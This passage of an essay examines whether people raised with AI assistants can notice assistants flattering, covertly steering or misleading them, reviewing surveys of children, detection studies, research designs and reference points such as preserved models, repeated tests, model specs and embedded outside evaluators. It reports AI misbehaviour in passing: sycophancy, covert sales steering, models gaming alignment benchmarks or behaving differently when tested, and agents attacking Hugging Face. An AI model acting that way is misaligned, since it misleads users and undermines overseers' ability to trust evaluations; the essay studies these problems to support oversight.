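People also need a reason to check. The Turkish students with GPT Base had their notes and textbook in front of them, so they could have looked up the right method whenever the chatbot was wrong. Bastani and colleagues estimated that the chatbot's users scored about 36 points out of 100 higher than students with only books on practice problems it always solved correctly, but about 9 points lower on those where its reasoning was always wrong. The notes and textbook did not make up for the errors, either because students didn't use them or because they couldn't tell which method was right.

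Omissions are especially hard to check. A laboratory can confirm that a growth a doctor removed was an adenoma, but it can't examine one that the doctor and the AI both missed. The girl with the flattering assistant could look up a grammar rule that it mentioned, but she has nothing to look up if it never mentions that her argument is circular.

Asking another assistant helps only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose two assistants each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, the second will be right on about 90 of the questions the first got wrong, and the disagreement will alert the user. If they make the same mistake on 60 questions, at most 40 of the first assistant's errors will show up this way. Even with unrelated mistakes, the user would also see about 90 disagreements where the first assistant was right. Someone who doesn't know the subject can't tell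 the two kinds apart, and needs a test or an expert to settle them.

Relying on experts works as long as some people keep the skill. In a letter published under the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors can sensibly practise less of what AI does well and focus on other tasks. They recommend that hospitals schedule regular work with the AI switched off and measure doctors' performance with and without it. In the same set of letters, Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend similar sessions for trainees, who might otherwise learn to look for the AI's markings instead of for polyps. Schools would need something similar for teachers as well as pupils. If the girl's teacher relies on the same assistant to mark essays, the teacher's opinion may only repeat the assistant's.

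## Tests and surveys of children, teenagers and young adults

Nobody has yet spent their whole childhood with AI assistants. The oldest children who could count as AI-native are about nine, and will turn 15 around 2032 and 18 around 2035. Until then, researchers can only test people who resemble an AI-native generation in some way, such as young children, teenagers who started using assistants partway through school, or adults who use them heavily. The tests are also indirect, since most measure whether people can recognise something AI has made and hardly any measure whether they notice an assistant misbehaving.

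### How many young people use assistants

Surveys give quite different figures, mainly because they count different things. For the Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI*, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) asked 1,458 American teenagers about chatbots in autumn 2025. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) covers 1,204 American children in March 2026 and also counts AI summaries in search results. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, gives its figures in *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026). The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reported in October on free-time use among another 1,211 American children.

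| Survey | Children | What counts as use | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| McClain and colleagues | US, 13–17 | Chatbots | 64% |
| Common Sense Media | US, 9–17 | Chatbots | 67% |
| Common Sense Media | US, 9–17 | Any AI, including search summaries | 86% |
| Ofcom | UK, 8–17 | AI | 56% |
| Youth AI Safety Institute | US, 9–17 | AI in free time | 65% |

Schoolwork is one of teenagers' main uses of chatbots. In the Pew survey, 54% had used one for schoolwork, compared with 26% in 2024, according to The Star's *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026). The rise is partly because the earlier survey asked only about ChatGPT. In August, Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026) put the figure at 70% and classed nearly two-thirds of those users as handing over some of their critical thinking.

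The girl in the earlier example, who shows an assistant all her homework, is still unusual. Only one in ten teenagers in the Pew survey did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, and only 35% had ever used one to edit their writing. Most children still have people to compare an assistant with. When Common Sense Media asked whom they would go to first for help with schoolwork, 58% chose a trusted adult and 23% a chatbot, though 38% of 16- and 17-year-olds chose a chatbot. Across all ages, only 5% would go to a chatbot first with a personal problem.

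According to the Youth AI Safety Institute, 36% of American nine-year-olds have used a chatbot or AI companion. (If the survey covered each age equally, it included about 135 nine-year-olds, so the true figure could easily be eight points higher or lower.) A study that sorted people by birth year alone would therefore count many children who have hardly used an assistant as having been raised with AI.

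### Children who couldn't tell AI content from human work

*Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence* (Langer, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 children aged 6 to 10. The children heard about a teacher and a "SmartBot" that could write and make pictures. They then saw or heard 128 items, including short texts, paintings and photographs of faces, and said which of the two had made each one. The children knew that half of the items were AI-generated. They were right 49% of the time, no better than guessing. Forty-nine adults aged 18 to 34 did the same task and got 59% right.

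Children whose parents reported more technology use at home were less accurate (r = −0.52, 95% confidence interval −0.73 to −0.24). Taken at face value, technology use would account for about 27% of the variation in accuracy. Age, vocabulary and abstract reasoning were not significantly related to accuracy, so they are unlikely to explain the result.

But the measure of technology use combined televisions, tablets, games consoles, voice assistants and robot vacuum cleaners. When the researchers asked about generative AI, every parent said their child had not used it. Some parents may have been wrong, since several children brought up AI without prompting. Even so, the study can't show how growing up with AI assistants affects children.

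The correlation may also be largely due to chance. If all 37 children had guessed on every item, their sensitivity scores (d′) would have had a standard deviation of about 0.22, and the actual standard deviation was 0.22. The children may therefore have differed little in real sensitivity, leaving little for technology use to explain. The spread is uncertain with so few children, so a real effect is still possible, but the finding needs a larger replication before it can be relied on much.

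Langer and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the effect, if it is real. Children who see a lot of AI content may come to regard it as normal and stop noticing what sets it apart, which would be a shifted baseline. Or they may be used to newer, more polished AI images and so have mistaken the cruder ones in the test for human work. If the second explanation is right, heavy users would do better on a test with up-to-date material.

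Neither explanation applies directly to the girl with the flattering assistant, because she knows that a machine wrote the praise. She needs to notice that she hasn't earned it, and a child could be unable to do that even if they recognised every AI-generated picture in the test.

### Young adults and false headlines

Judging whether a headline is true is somewhat closer to checking an assistant's answers. The Misinformation Susceptibility Test asks people to sort headlines into real and false. In a study that gave the test to people in 24 countries, Generation Z was among the most vulnerable groups, according to PANGEA Lab's *“Hot Paper” Spotlight* (2025), a summary by one of the research groups involved. ScienceAlert gives the number of participants as 66,242 and adds that the differences between groups "weren't huge".

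The young participants in the international study may not be typical of young people, so the result is less certain than the large sample makes it look. The study's American participants averaged 17.64 points, according to ASIS International's *Who is Most Susceptible to False or Misleading News?*. When the polling company YouGov gave a 20-headline version of the test to 1,516 American adults in April 2023, they got 65% right, or about 13 out of 20. The people in the international study were evidently much better at the test than Americans in general.

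The YouGov poll found a larger age gap. *The Misinformation Susceptibility Test*, from the University of Cambridge, reports that 11% of 18- to 29-year-olds got more than 16 headlines right, compared with 36% of people aged 65 or over. Ten or fewer were right for 36% of the younger group and 9% of the older group. ChatGPT had been available for less than five months at the time, so growing up with assistants can't have caused this gap. If a survey in 2035 finds that young adults are worse than older adults at spotting an assistant's false claims, it may only be measuring the same gap.

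A score of this kind also mixes sensitivity with threshold. On a test with equal numbers of real and false headlines, someone who believes everything and someone who believes nothing both get half the answers right. Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2026) used signal detection theory to measure the two separately in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, and studies of AI-native people will need to do the same.

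The international study also found that Generation Z judged its own ability more accurately than other groups did, while educated people tended to overestimate theirs, according to Thred's *New research suggests Gen Z most at risk of misinformation*. This is more encouraging, because people who know they are poor judges have a reason to look things up or ask somebody.

### A chatbot that was trustworthy because it did its job

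Some children consider a chatbot trustworthy if it does what its maker intended, a standard that a company's manipulative chatbot could also meet. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) had 115 young people build chatbots in workshops. Of the 34 chatbots that the 10- to 13-year-olds made for fun, five gave wrong answers on purpose and another five gave nonsense or went off topic. One pupil had built a chatbot that told the truth and another that didn't, and called both "pretty trustworthy, because they both do what they're meant to do".

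The pupil had put the fault there and so already knew about it. It is also sensible for someone who builds a machine to call it trustworthy when it works as planned. But this test is unreliable when someone else built the machine. A shopping assistant that steers customers towards sellers who pay for it is also working as planned, so a child who applied the same test would find nothing wrong. However, the remark comes from one pupil, and nobody asked whether the pupil would say the same about a company's chatbot.

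The pupils also set how confident their chatbots sounded and how openly they explained their limits, each on a scale from 1 to 3:

| Age | Chatbots | Confidence | Openness about limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7–9 | 44 | 2.68 | 2.18 |
| 10–13 | 58 | 2.62 | 2.28 |
| 14–18 | 17 | 2.29 | 2.59 |

Younger pupils chose more confidence, and the oldest chose more openness. Children who meet AI earlier may trust a confident machine more, but it is at least as likely that eight-year-olds have always liked confident answers and grow out of it. The age groups also attended different workshops. The youngest had a three-week summer programme at rural schools, the middle group a two-day camp, and the oldest a six-week online course. Ozturk and colleagues rightly treat the age differences as ideas for later research.

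One of the oldest pupils had a chatbot that refused to admit mistakes. The pupil turned down its confidence and assertiveness, and it would then agree and change its answer when told it was wrong. The pupil seems to have tested this only when the chatbot really was wrong. A teenager who was checking carefully for one fault could therefore have introduced another, sycophancy, because the chatbot may also change a correct answer when the user wrongly objects.

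The workshops came close to directly testing whether pupils notice false answers. The software secretly replaced some of the chatbots' answers with plausible false ones whenever a pupil's instructions were vague. At least one pupil noticed and added a rule telling the chatbot to check its information. But Ozturk and colleagues don't report how many of the false answers pupils caught, or how often they suspected true ones. Calculating d′ and c would require both figures, which a similar workshop could collect fairly easily.

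### Practice seems to help

*Detecting AI Impostors* (Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which middle schoolers at a summer camp became better at spotting chatbots. Three pupils chatted anonymously with each other and with three bots, each pretending to be one of the pupils. After each round, the pupils voted on who was a bot. Before the second day's games, the pupils filled in worksheets about their interests and slang, which the researchers used to make the bots more convincing.

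The bots became more like the pupils, yet the share of votes that correctly identified a bot rose from 79.3% to 86.7%. The evidence for this improvement is modest. A simple comparison of the two days gives p = 0.10, though the difference was significant in a fuller statistical model of 215 votes.

The percentages are also less impressive than they look. At the start of a game, three of a pupil's five suspects were bots, so a random vote would be right 60% of the time. Each pupil could also easily recognise the bot impersonating them.

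The pupils improved by asking questions that only someone in the room could answer, such as what colour the wall was, and by coordinating their votes more. Such questions rose from 3.0% of messages on the first day, when the pupils wrote a lot of random messages, to 15.4% on the second. One pupil asked how many people were in the chat, and the bot answered six, when every pupil knew that there were three. Neither checking facts nor consulting each other requires any memory of life before AI.

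The middle schoolers knew, however, that bots were present, and the point of the game was to find them, whereas the book buyers in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues had no reason to look for a sales pitch. No adults played the game, so it can't show whether middle schoolers are better or worse than adults at spotting bots.

Stronger evidence that experience can sharpen people's judgement comes from adults. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid freelancers to decide whether articles were the work of a person or an AI. On the first 60 articles, the groups did very differently:

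| Group | AI articles caught | Human articles wrongly flagged | d′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four people who rarely or never used AI for writing | 57% | 52% | About 0.1 |
| Five people who often used AI for writing | 93% | 3% | About 3.3 |

The five frequent users went on to judge 300 articles in all, and their majority vote was wrong about only one. Nobody told them which answers were right, and they had learned the skill from at most a few years of ordinary use. The inexperienced group was nearly as confident, averaging 4.0 on a five-point scale compared with 4.4 for the frequent users.

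Heavy users had read far more AI text than the others and were much more sensitive to it, which seems to conflict with the idea that people stop noticing what they are used to. A likely reason is that they still had plenty of human writing to compare it with. Someone who had read almost nothing but AI text might not find its patterns odd, but Russell and colleagues had no such readers to test.

The researchers also chose their experts selectively. One person in their first group of five did almost perfectly, so they recruited four more with a similar background. These people wrote and edited for a living, which may explain some of their skill. A teenager who uses a chatbot just as often, but mainly for homework answers, may not learn nearly as much.

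A new model can also make this skill outdated. One of the five experts caught between 87% and 100% of the AI articles in the first three rounds. The same expert caught 17% after the researchers switched to OpenAI's newer o1-Pro, and none after they asked the model to make its writing seem more human. The expert had relied too much on signs of informality, which the new model could imitate.

Recognising AI writing overlaps a little with recognising bad writing. The experts' clues included stock phrases, a lack of originality and vaguely optimistic conclusions, which are faults in any essay. Someone who has learned to spot them might also notice when an assistant's feedback is formulaic. But an assistant can give wrong advice or covertly steer someone without showing any of these faults in its writing.

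### Distrust is different from noticing

Young people have mixed feelings about AI. In the Pew survey, 36% of teenagers expected AI to have a positive effect on their own lives over the next 20 years, and 15% expected a negative one. They were less optimistic about its effect on society, which 31% expected to be positive and 26% negative. About a third of those who expected AI to harm society mentioned overreliance or the loss of critical thinking or creativity. In a survey of families by Common Sense Media, six in ten teenagers agreed that by the time they are adults, people will be unable to function without AI. Even among the teenage users surveyed by the Youth AI Safety Institute, only 11% said that they enjoyed AI "a lot".

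These results are some evidence against the idea that young people accept assistants without question. They don't show that distrust is growing, because each figure comes from a single survey. Distrust also protects people less than one might hope. A teenager who thinks AI is bad for society may still believe what it writes about an essay. A teenager who doubts every reply has a lower threshold (c), but not necessarily better sensitivity (d′).

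Ofcom compared teenagers' confidence in recognising AI-generated content with their performance on one AI-generated image. Of the 52% who felt confident, a quarter failed to identify the image as AI-generated. One image is a very short test, but the result suggests that confidence is a poor guide to ability. Among teenage AI users, 43% said they would trust an AI-generated news article less than one written by a human, while 40% said they would trust it as much or more.

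Common Sense Media found that only 35% of children rejected the statement that AI can tell true things from false ones. Among children who said they knew a lot about AI, the figure was 37%. The survey treats rejecting the statement as the right answer, which is debatable. Current assistants correctly identify many false claims, so a child who accepts the statement may have a reasonable view of what they can usually do. It would be more useful to know whether the same child checks answers that matter.

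In the same survey, 17% of children who had used chatbots said that one had shown them something that wasn't OK or wasn't meant for someone their age. The figure was 16% for 9- to 12-year-olds and 21% for 16- and 17-year-olds, so even the youngest seem to notice some faults of this kind. But nobody knows how many children saw such material without objecting. The question also probably made children think of sex and violence rather than flattery or hidden advertising.

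Of the children who had noticed a problem, 33% told a trusted adult about the latest incident and 53% did not. So only about 6% of chatbot users both noticed a problem and told an adult.

### Why comparing ages can't settle the question

Any gap between teenagers and older adults in a single study could come from youth and inexperience rather than from growing up with AI. Testing people again in later years helps less than it might seem, because of a simple piece of arithmetic:

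birth year = test year − age

Anyone who knows two of these numbers also knows the third, so a study can't change one while holding both of the others still. Suppose researchers describe people's scores with a straight-line model:

score = constant + a × age + b × birth year + t × test year

If a, b and t are the per-year effects of age, birth year and test year, researchers could add any number to a and b, subtract it from t, and get exactly the same predictions, because age plus birth year minus test year is always zero. The data therefore can't show which set of values is right, however many people take part.

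An invented example shows why this matters here. Imagine that researchers test 15- and 25-year-olds in 2027 and again in 2037, and record how many notice that an assistant is flattering them:

| Test year | 15-year-olds who notice | 25-year-olds who notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | 30% (born 2012) | 40% (born 2002) |
| 2037 | 20% (born 2022) | 30% (born 2012) |

The table fits two explanations equally well, and they are the two main versions of the argument about shifting baselines. The first is a cohort effect, which is the worry about AI-native people. People born in 2002 notice 40% of the time, those born in 2012 notice 30% and those born in 2022 notice 20%, and nobody changes as they get older. The second is that people may get ten points better at noticing between the ages of 15 and 25, while everyone gets ten points worse between 2027 and 2037. In that case growing up with AI makes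 no difference, and the whole population is getting used to flattery. In this example, collecting more data of the same kind could not show which explanation is right.

Researchers sometimes separate the effects of age, birth year and year of study by assuming that one of them is zero. That assumption would be hard to defend here, because children's judgement develops with age, assistants change from year to year, and the effect of birth year is what researchers want to measure.

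### A design that could separate them

A better study would test people of the same age in different years on the same assistant replies, and compare heavy users of assistants with light users. Keeping age constant removes differences in maturity. Reusing the same replies rules out the possibility that scores fall only because assistants have become subtler. Comparing heavy and light users helps separate the effects of growing up with AI from everything else that changes over ten years.

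Suppose the researchers test 15-year-olds in 2027 and 2037 with a mixture of honest and flattering replies, and calculate d′ for each group. The numbers are again invented:

| 15-year-olds | d′ in 2027 | d′ in 2037 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heavy users | 1.2 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| Light users | 1.2 | 1.1 | −0.1 |

Anything that affected all teenagers, such as a change in how schools teach writing, should show up in both rows. Subtracting one change from the other leaves −0.3, the estimated effect of heavier exposure. The researchers would do the same calculation for c, which should rise if the baseline has shifted.

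The subtraction works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, and children don't become heavy users at random. Common Sense Media found that 56% of children who struggle to focus on assignments use AI for schoolwork at least weekly, compared with 45% of other children. If more struggling pupils take up AI, the heavy users' average score will fall even if AI does them no harm. A better study would compare children whose exposure differs for reasons outside their families' control, such as a school district's ban. Light users may also pick up standards from friends who are heavy users, which would make the measured effect too small.

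The AI-native claim is also hard to test because it is about both starting young and using AI a lot. At 15, a child who started at five has had ten years of use, while one who started at twelve has had three. If the first child does worse, the cause could be the early start or the extra seven years. Researchers would need records of how much each child used an assistant to compare early and late starters with similar total use.

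Fixed material may also become dated. Teenagers in 2037 might spot the flattery in replies written in 2027 only because the style is old, just as people easily notice the sales patter in an old advert. The researchers could reduce this problem by adding a second set of new replies each time and having independent judges rate how much flattery each reply contains.

Such a study would also have to be much larger than the ones with children so far, such as the one by Langer and colleagues, which tested 37. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 30% in the share of teenagers who notice a fault, researchers need about 350 teenagers in each year. Detecting a ten-point difference between the changes in two groups takes about 700 from each group in each year, or about 2,800 in all.

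Two existing projects could provide part of the framework. Common Sense Media plans to survey new groups of American children in later years, so children of the same age could be compared across years. Ofcom's *Children’s Media Lives* (2026) is part of a project that has tried to visit the same British children every year since 2014, replacing those who turn 18 or leave. Its interviews can show how a particular child's habits develop, but following the same children mixes the effects of getting older with those of changes over the years. Either project could add a short test with good and bad replies. The first round is urgent because, from about 2032, no 15-year-olds will have started school before ChatGPT.

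## Reference points that do not depend on memory

Until researchers can test people raised with AI, it makes sense to keep some reference points that nobody has to remember. Ecologists have had to do this already, because no one alive has seen most of what has disappeared. Soga and Gaston propose four remedies for shifting baselines, and each has a rough counterpart for AI:

| Remedy in ecology | Counterpart for AI | Main weakness |
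| --- | --- | --- |
| Restore places, as in Zealandia, a 225-hectare sanctuary in Wellington | Old models that companies can run again | Few people can use them |
| Collect records, as in eBird's 300 million bird sightings | Repeated tests, published rules and outside evaluators' reports | Tests leak, and companies rewrite rules and redact reports |
| Give people more contact with nature | Time spent working without AI | Hardly anyone avoids AI completely |
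| Teach people about nature | Lessons in which pupils catch AI making mistakes | The mistakes go out of date |

Soga and Gaston add that no single baseline is correct. Few people would want to return to the assistants of 2022, which invented facts far more often than current ones. An old model or test result can show that an assistant has changed, but someone still has to decide whether the change is for the worse.

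### Old models that can run again

Unlike the Gulf of California of the 1940s, an old AI model can be brought back if the company that made it has kept the weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every model it releases to the public, and of future models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It makes this promise partly because researchers can learn from comparing past models with current ones.

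A researcher in 2035 could give the same essay to a model from 2025 and a new model and compare their comments, without relying on anyone's memory of what assistants used to be like.

The public may not be able to make this comparison, though. Anthropic doesn't promise public access to retired models, because the cost of offering models rises roughly in proportion to their number, but it is exploring ways to keep some available. In January it retired Claude Opus 3, the first model to go through its full retirement process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Users can still access that model, according to *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary by the software vendor OwnYourAI. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, called Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights a step beyond anything seen at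 other AI companies. OpenAI lets programmers use some models that it has removed from ChatGPT, but this is not a promise to keep them. Models with published weights are more likely to remain available, since anyone who has downloaded a copy can keep running it.

A stored model is also only part of an assistant. The company adds a system prompt, default settings and the servers that deliver the replies. All six faults that Anthropic reported in Claude in 2025 and 2026 were in these other parts, so comparing old and new weights would have missed them. To reproduce what users experienced, a company would also have to store each version's prompt and settings.

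Stored older models help people notice only slow decline. Every model that Conlon and Schwardmann tested was sycophantic, so the girl whose assistant praises all her homework would probably get praise from a stored model too. She would learn more from essays that a strict teacher marked in 2015.

### Tests repeated on every release

A developer could give each new model the same 400 flawed essays and count how often it points out the main flaw. If the count fell from one version to the next, that would reveal a decline that users might never notice. OpenAI has done some work of this kind, testing how well its models follow an earlier version of its Model Spec on expert-reviewed prompts, according to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*. METR (2025) planned to begin tracking unintended model behaviours over time in 2026.

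Unfortunately, tests wear out. Companies train models on text from the web, and published test questions end up there along with discussions of the right answers. In the simplest case, a model behaves perfectly on the share of questions that has leaked, L, and flatters at its true rate, p, on the rest:

measured flattery = (1 − L) × p

If an assistant's true rate of flattery rises from 40% to 60%, but half the test questions leak and it learns not to flatter on those, measured flattery falls from 40% to 30%. Its score improves even though it has got worse. New, unpublished questions would reveal the problem, because the assistant would flatter on 60% of them.

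A good test score can also mislead even when the model hasn't seen the questions. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that it is hard to tell whether training has taught models to game them. Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) refers to earlier work with OpenAI showing that this affects their behaviour.

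Stored models solve much of the leakage problem, because researchers can compare them with newer models on a new test. If researchers write the questions in 2035, after both models have finished training, neither model can have seen them. But the newer model may be better at recognising a test, which would make it look better than it is.

The graders' standards can drift too. If a developer replaces the AI grader with each generation, a change in the scores may come from the grader. People may judge each reply against the ones they have recently seen, as they did with the blue and purple dots. The developer could keep one AI grader throughout, or mix old and new replies so that human graders can't tell which is which.

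Even a well-kept test covers only what somebody thought to measure. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

### A written standard that moved

A written rule is useful to someone who has never used a better assistant. Under an earlier version of the Model Spec, as OpenAI summarised it, models were supposed to avoid steering users with an agenda. A book buyer who knew this rule would have grounds to object to a covert sales pitch, but would still have to notice it.

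Written standards can change as well. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents them as a guide for situations that instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company also changed some default behaviours and dropped much of its detailed guidance on style.

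Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice, with the strictest prohibitions unchanged. But OpenAI had removed "Love humanity" and "be curious" as separate sections, and Mowshowitz objected to treating these as matters of style. OpenAI also moved a rule about controlling the side effects of a model's actions from the root level, which users can't override, to the user level, which they can. Some changes tightened the standard. A new section requires models to support human oversight and correction, and the text criticises models that aim for immediate approval, as the girl's assistant appears to.

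OpenAI's rewrite of the Spec shows that a company can move its own reference point in a day, though this change doesn't look like a decline. The earlier version still exists, unlike a person's earlier idea of normal, because OpenAI publishes the Spec in dated versions. Mowshowitz could therefore compare the versions without relying on memory.

Checking whether an assistant has departed from its standard means comparing its replies with a particular version of that standard. OpenAI has conceded that its current models don't yet fully meet the new Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report. A reply that breaks a rule may therefore mean that the model has got worse, or only that it doesn't yet meet the new version. A company could also relax each rule its models break and go on reporting full compliance. Testing new models against old versions of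 the Spec would expose this.

OpenAI's move from detailed rules to broad values will make its models' behaviour harder for outsiders to check, though the company may be right that capable models need judgement more than detailed rules. Two people can usually agree on whether a reply opened with a compliment, but they may disagree about whether it showed care. In March, OpenAI said the Spec also contains promises about what the company intends when it trains models, and nobody can verify those by reading a chatbot's replies.

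### Evaluators inside the companies

Verifying such promises requires access to the company. Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught that problem, because it arose much earlier in development. In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.

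Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto the team's conclusions, though it can require some redactions. OpenAI chose Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms for Transluce, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes those for Apollo Research in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

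| Evaluator and company | Length and access | Limits on what it can publish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with access similar to an employee's | Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with narrower access | OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
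| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, with access to a few models and internal tests | OpenAI can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication. Apollo and Transluce can disclose when restrictions have affected their conclusions. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx criticises the arrangement because none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages and only two seem free to talk to staff. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

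METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It gives METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help rival developers. That reason is plausible, but the redactions make the report a poor reference point. A reader in 2035 could compare METR's conclusions with later ones, but could not check whether the evaluators' standards had shifted in the meantime. Transluce's arrangement deals with part of this problem, because a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. If the committee keeps them, later evaluators could use them.

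One short assessment can't reveal a slow change. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least every quarter. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). If each team uses different methods, no one can tell whether a difference between two reports comes from the models or the methods.

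Most of the OpenAI evaluators' work also concerns other dangers, such as models working covertly against their developers. Transluce's review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception and manipulation comes closest to the girl's problem. None of these evaluators has announced a check on whether assistants give children honest feedback.

### Pupils who use less AI

People who use little AI could serve as a reference point. The two largest school districts in the United States, New York City and Los Angeles, may have created such a group. "AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?" (Education Week, September 2026) reports that New York announced a ban on students' use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students.

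Comparing the two bans could help isolate the effect of access to AI at school. In New York, the ban covers eighth-graders but not ninth-graders, who are also a year older. In Los Angeles, it covers both grades, so the gap between them gives an estimate of the effect of being a year older. Subtracting this gap from the one in New York would leave the effect of access, as long as nothing else about starting high school differs between the cities.

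That effect would be hard to detect, because many children already use AI at home and a school ban doesn't stop them. Suppose heavy use lowers sensitivity (d′) by 0.3, and the ban reduces the share of heavy users from 60% to 45%. The difference between the groups' averages would be 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045. The required sample is inversely proportional to the square of this difference, so researchers would need about 44 times as many pupils as they would to detect a difference of 0.3.

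Most of these pupils could also have used assistants before the bans, and some of their teachers may still use AI to write worksheets or mark essays. A district could lift its ban before researchers had learned anything about the effects of years of exposure.

Pupils who rarely use AI may have kept stricter standards without being good at spotting an assistant's faults. In the study by Russell and colleagues, people who rarely or never used AI for writing could hardly tell AI articles from human ones. These pupils can offer work done without AI and some idea of how it feels to get an essay back from a person.

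### Mistakes that children can see

In *AI just keeps guessing* (Dangol, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), 21 children aged 6 to 11 looked for mistakes in an AI's answers to visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows coloured grids before and after some change. The player works out the rule, such as "colour the shortest bar red", and applies it to a new grid. The children tried a puzzle, then asked GPT-4o to solve it and explain its answer. They could also give it hints.

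Even children who couldn't yet read fluently quickly saw when the AI's grid was wrong. They were surprised and amused, especially when it failed at puzzles they found easy. A child who has solved the puzzle has the right answer to compare with the AI's, so they don't need to remember life before AI to notice the error.

Written answers are harder to check. Dangol and colleagues cite earlier research in which children who knew a lot about Pokémon or Star Wars readily spotted ChatGPT's mistakes about them. But children trusted its incorrect solution to a multiplication problem because the steps looked logical. This supports the idea that knowing the subject matters more than knowing about AI in general.

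The study took place over two design sessions and was not a controlled trial. It shows that young children can find visible errors, but not that they will later question a paragraph of history or unearned praise. The flattered girl has no equivalent of a correct grid to compare with the comments on her essay. An exercise closer to her situation would give pupils an essay with a known flaw and several sets of comments, only some of which mention the flaw.

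These lessons also go out of date quickly. Dangol and colleagues chose the puzzles because AI systems were bad at them, but newer models solve many more of them. Teachers would have to find new errors each year or use a stored copy of an old model. A lesson in which AI keeps failing might also teach children to distrust everything it produces, which would change their threshold (c) without improving their sensitivity. Mixing right and wrong answers would avoid that.

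A single lesson may not prepare children for errors that have become rare. People searching simulated luggage were more likely to miss a weapon when few bags contained one. Airports therefore add images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags, then tell the screener which weapons were fake. A school's AI assistant could similarly make an occasional false statement, provided it corrected the statement soon afterwards.

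### Talk between generations

Parents and teachers could tell children what feedback used to be like. Jones and colleagues called for more communication between generations after their survey on British birds, according to Anthropocene. But the study didn't test whether such communication works, and participants reported getting their information from personal experience or books.

Other evidence is mixed at best. Knowledge of the river dolphin faded along the Yangtze despite close ties between old and young, and the students in Beijing taught their roommates little. Soga and Gaston are more hopeful about teaching adults, who could pass on what they learn to children. They cite a one-day programme in city gardens that improved adults' knowledge of local plants and animals, though this isn't evidence that children learned anything.

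Parents' memories may also be wrong, since people tend to remember the past as better than it was. A parent who has kept an old school essay can show the child the teacher's comments instead of relying on memory. The child could then ask an assistant to mark the same essay and compare its comments with the teacher's.

### Who has to notice

Perhaps most people don't need to notice misbehavior themselves. Few people can test their drinking water for lead, but many are safe because a laboratory tests it for them. The five experienced readers in the study by Russell and colleagues were nearly always right when they pooled their votes. A small group with stored models, new tests and inside access could plausibly detect a slow rise in flattery that a billion users had missed.

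Ordinary users can help detect misbehavior even if each of them notices very little. In the book experiment, 22.3% of people reported bias when the assistant was persuading them, compared with 10.7% when it was neutral. One person's answer is weak evidence, but if researchers asked 200 people about each version, they would detect a difference of this size nearly nine times in ten. They would need the neutral version for comparison, because without it they couldn't tell whether 22.3% was high. Users also report faults that nobody thought to test for, as Anthropic found in 2025.

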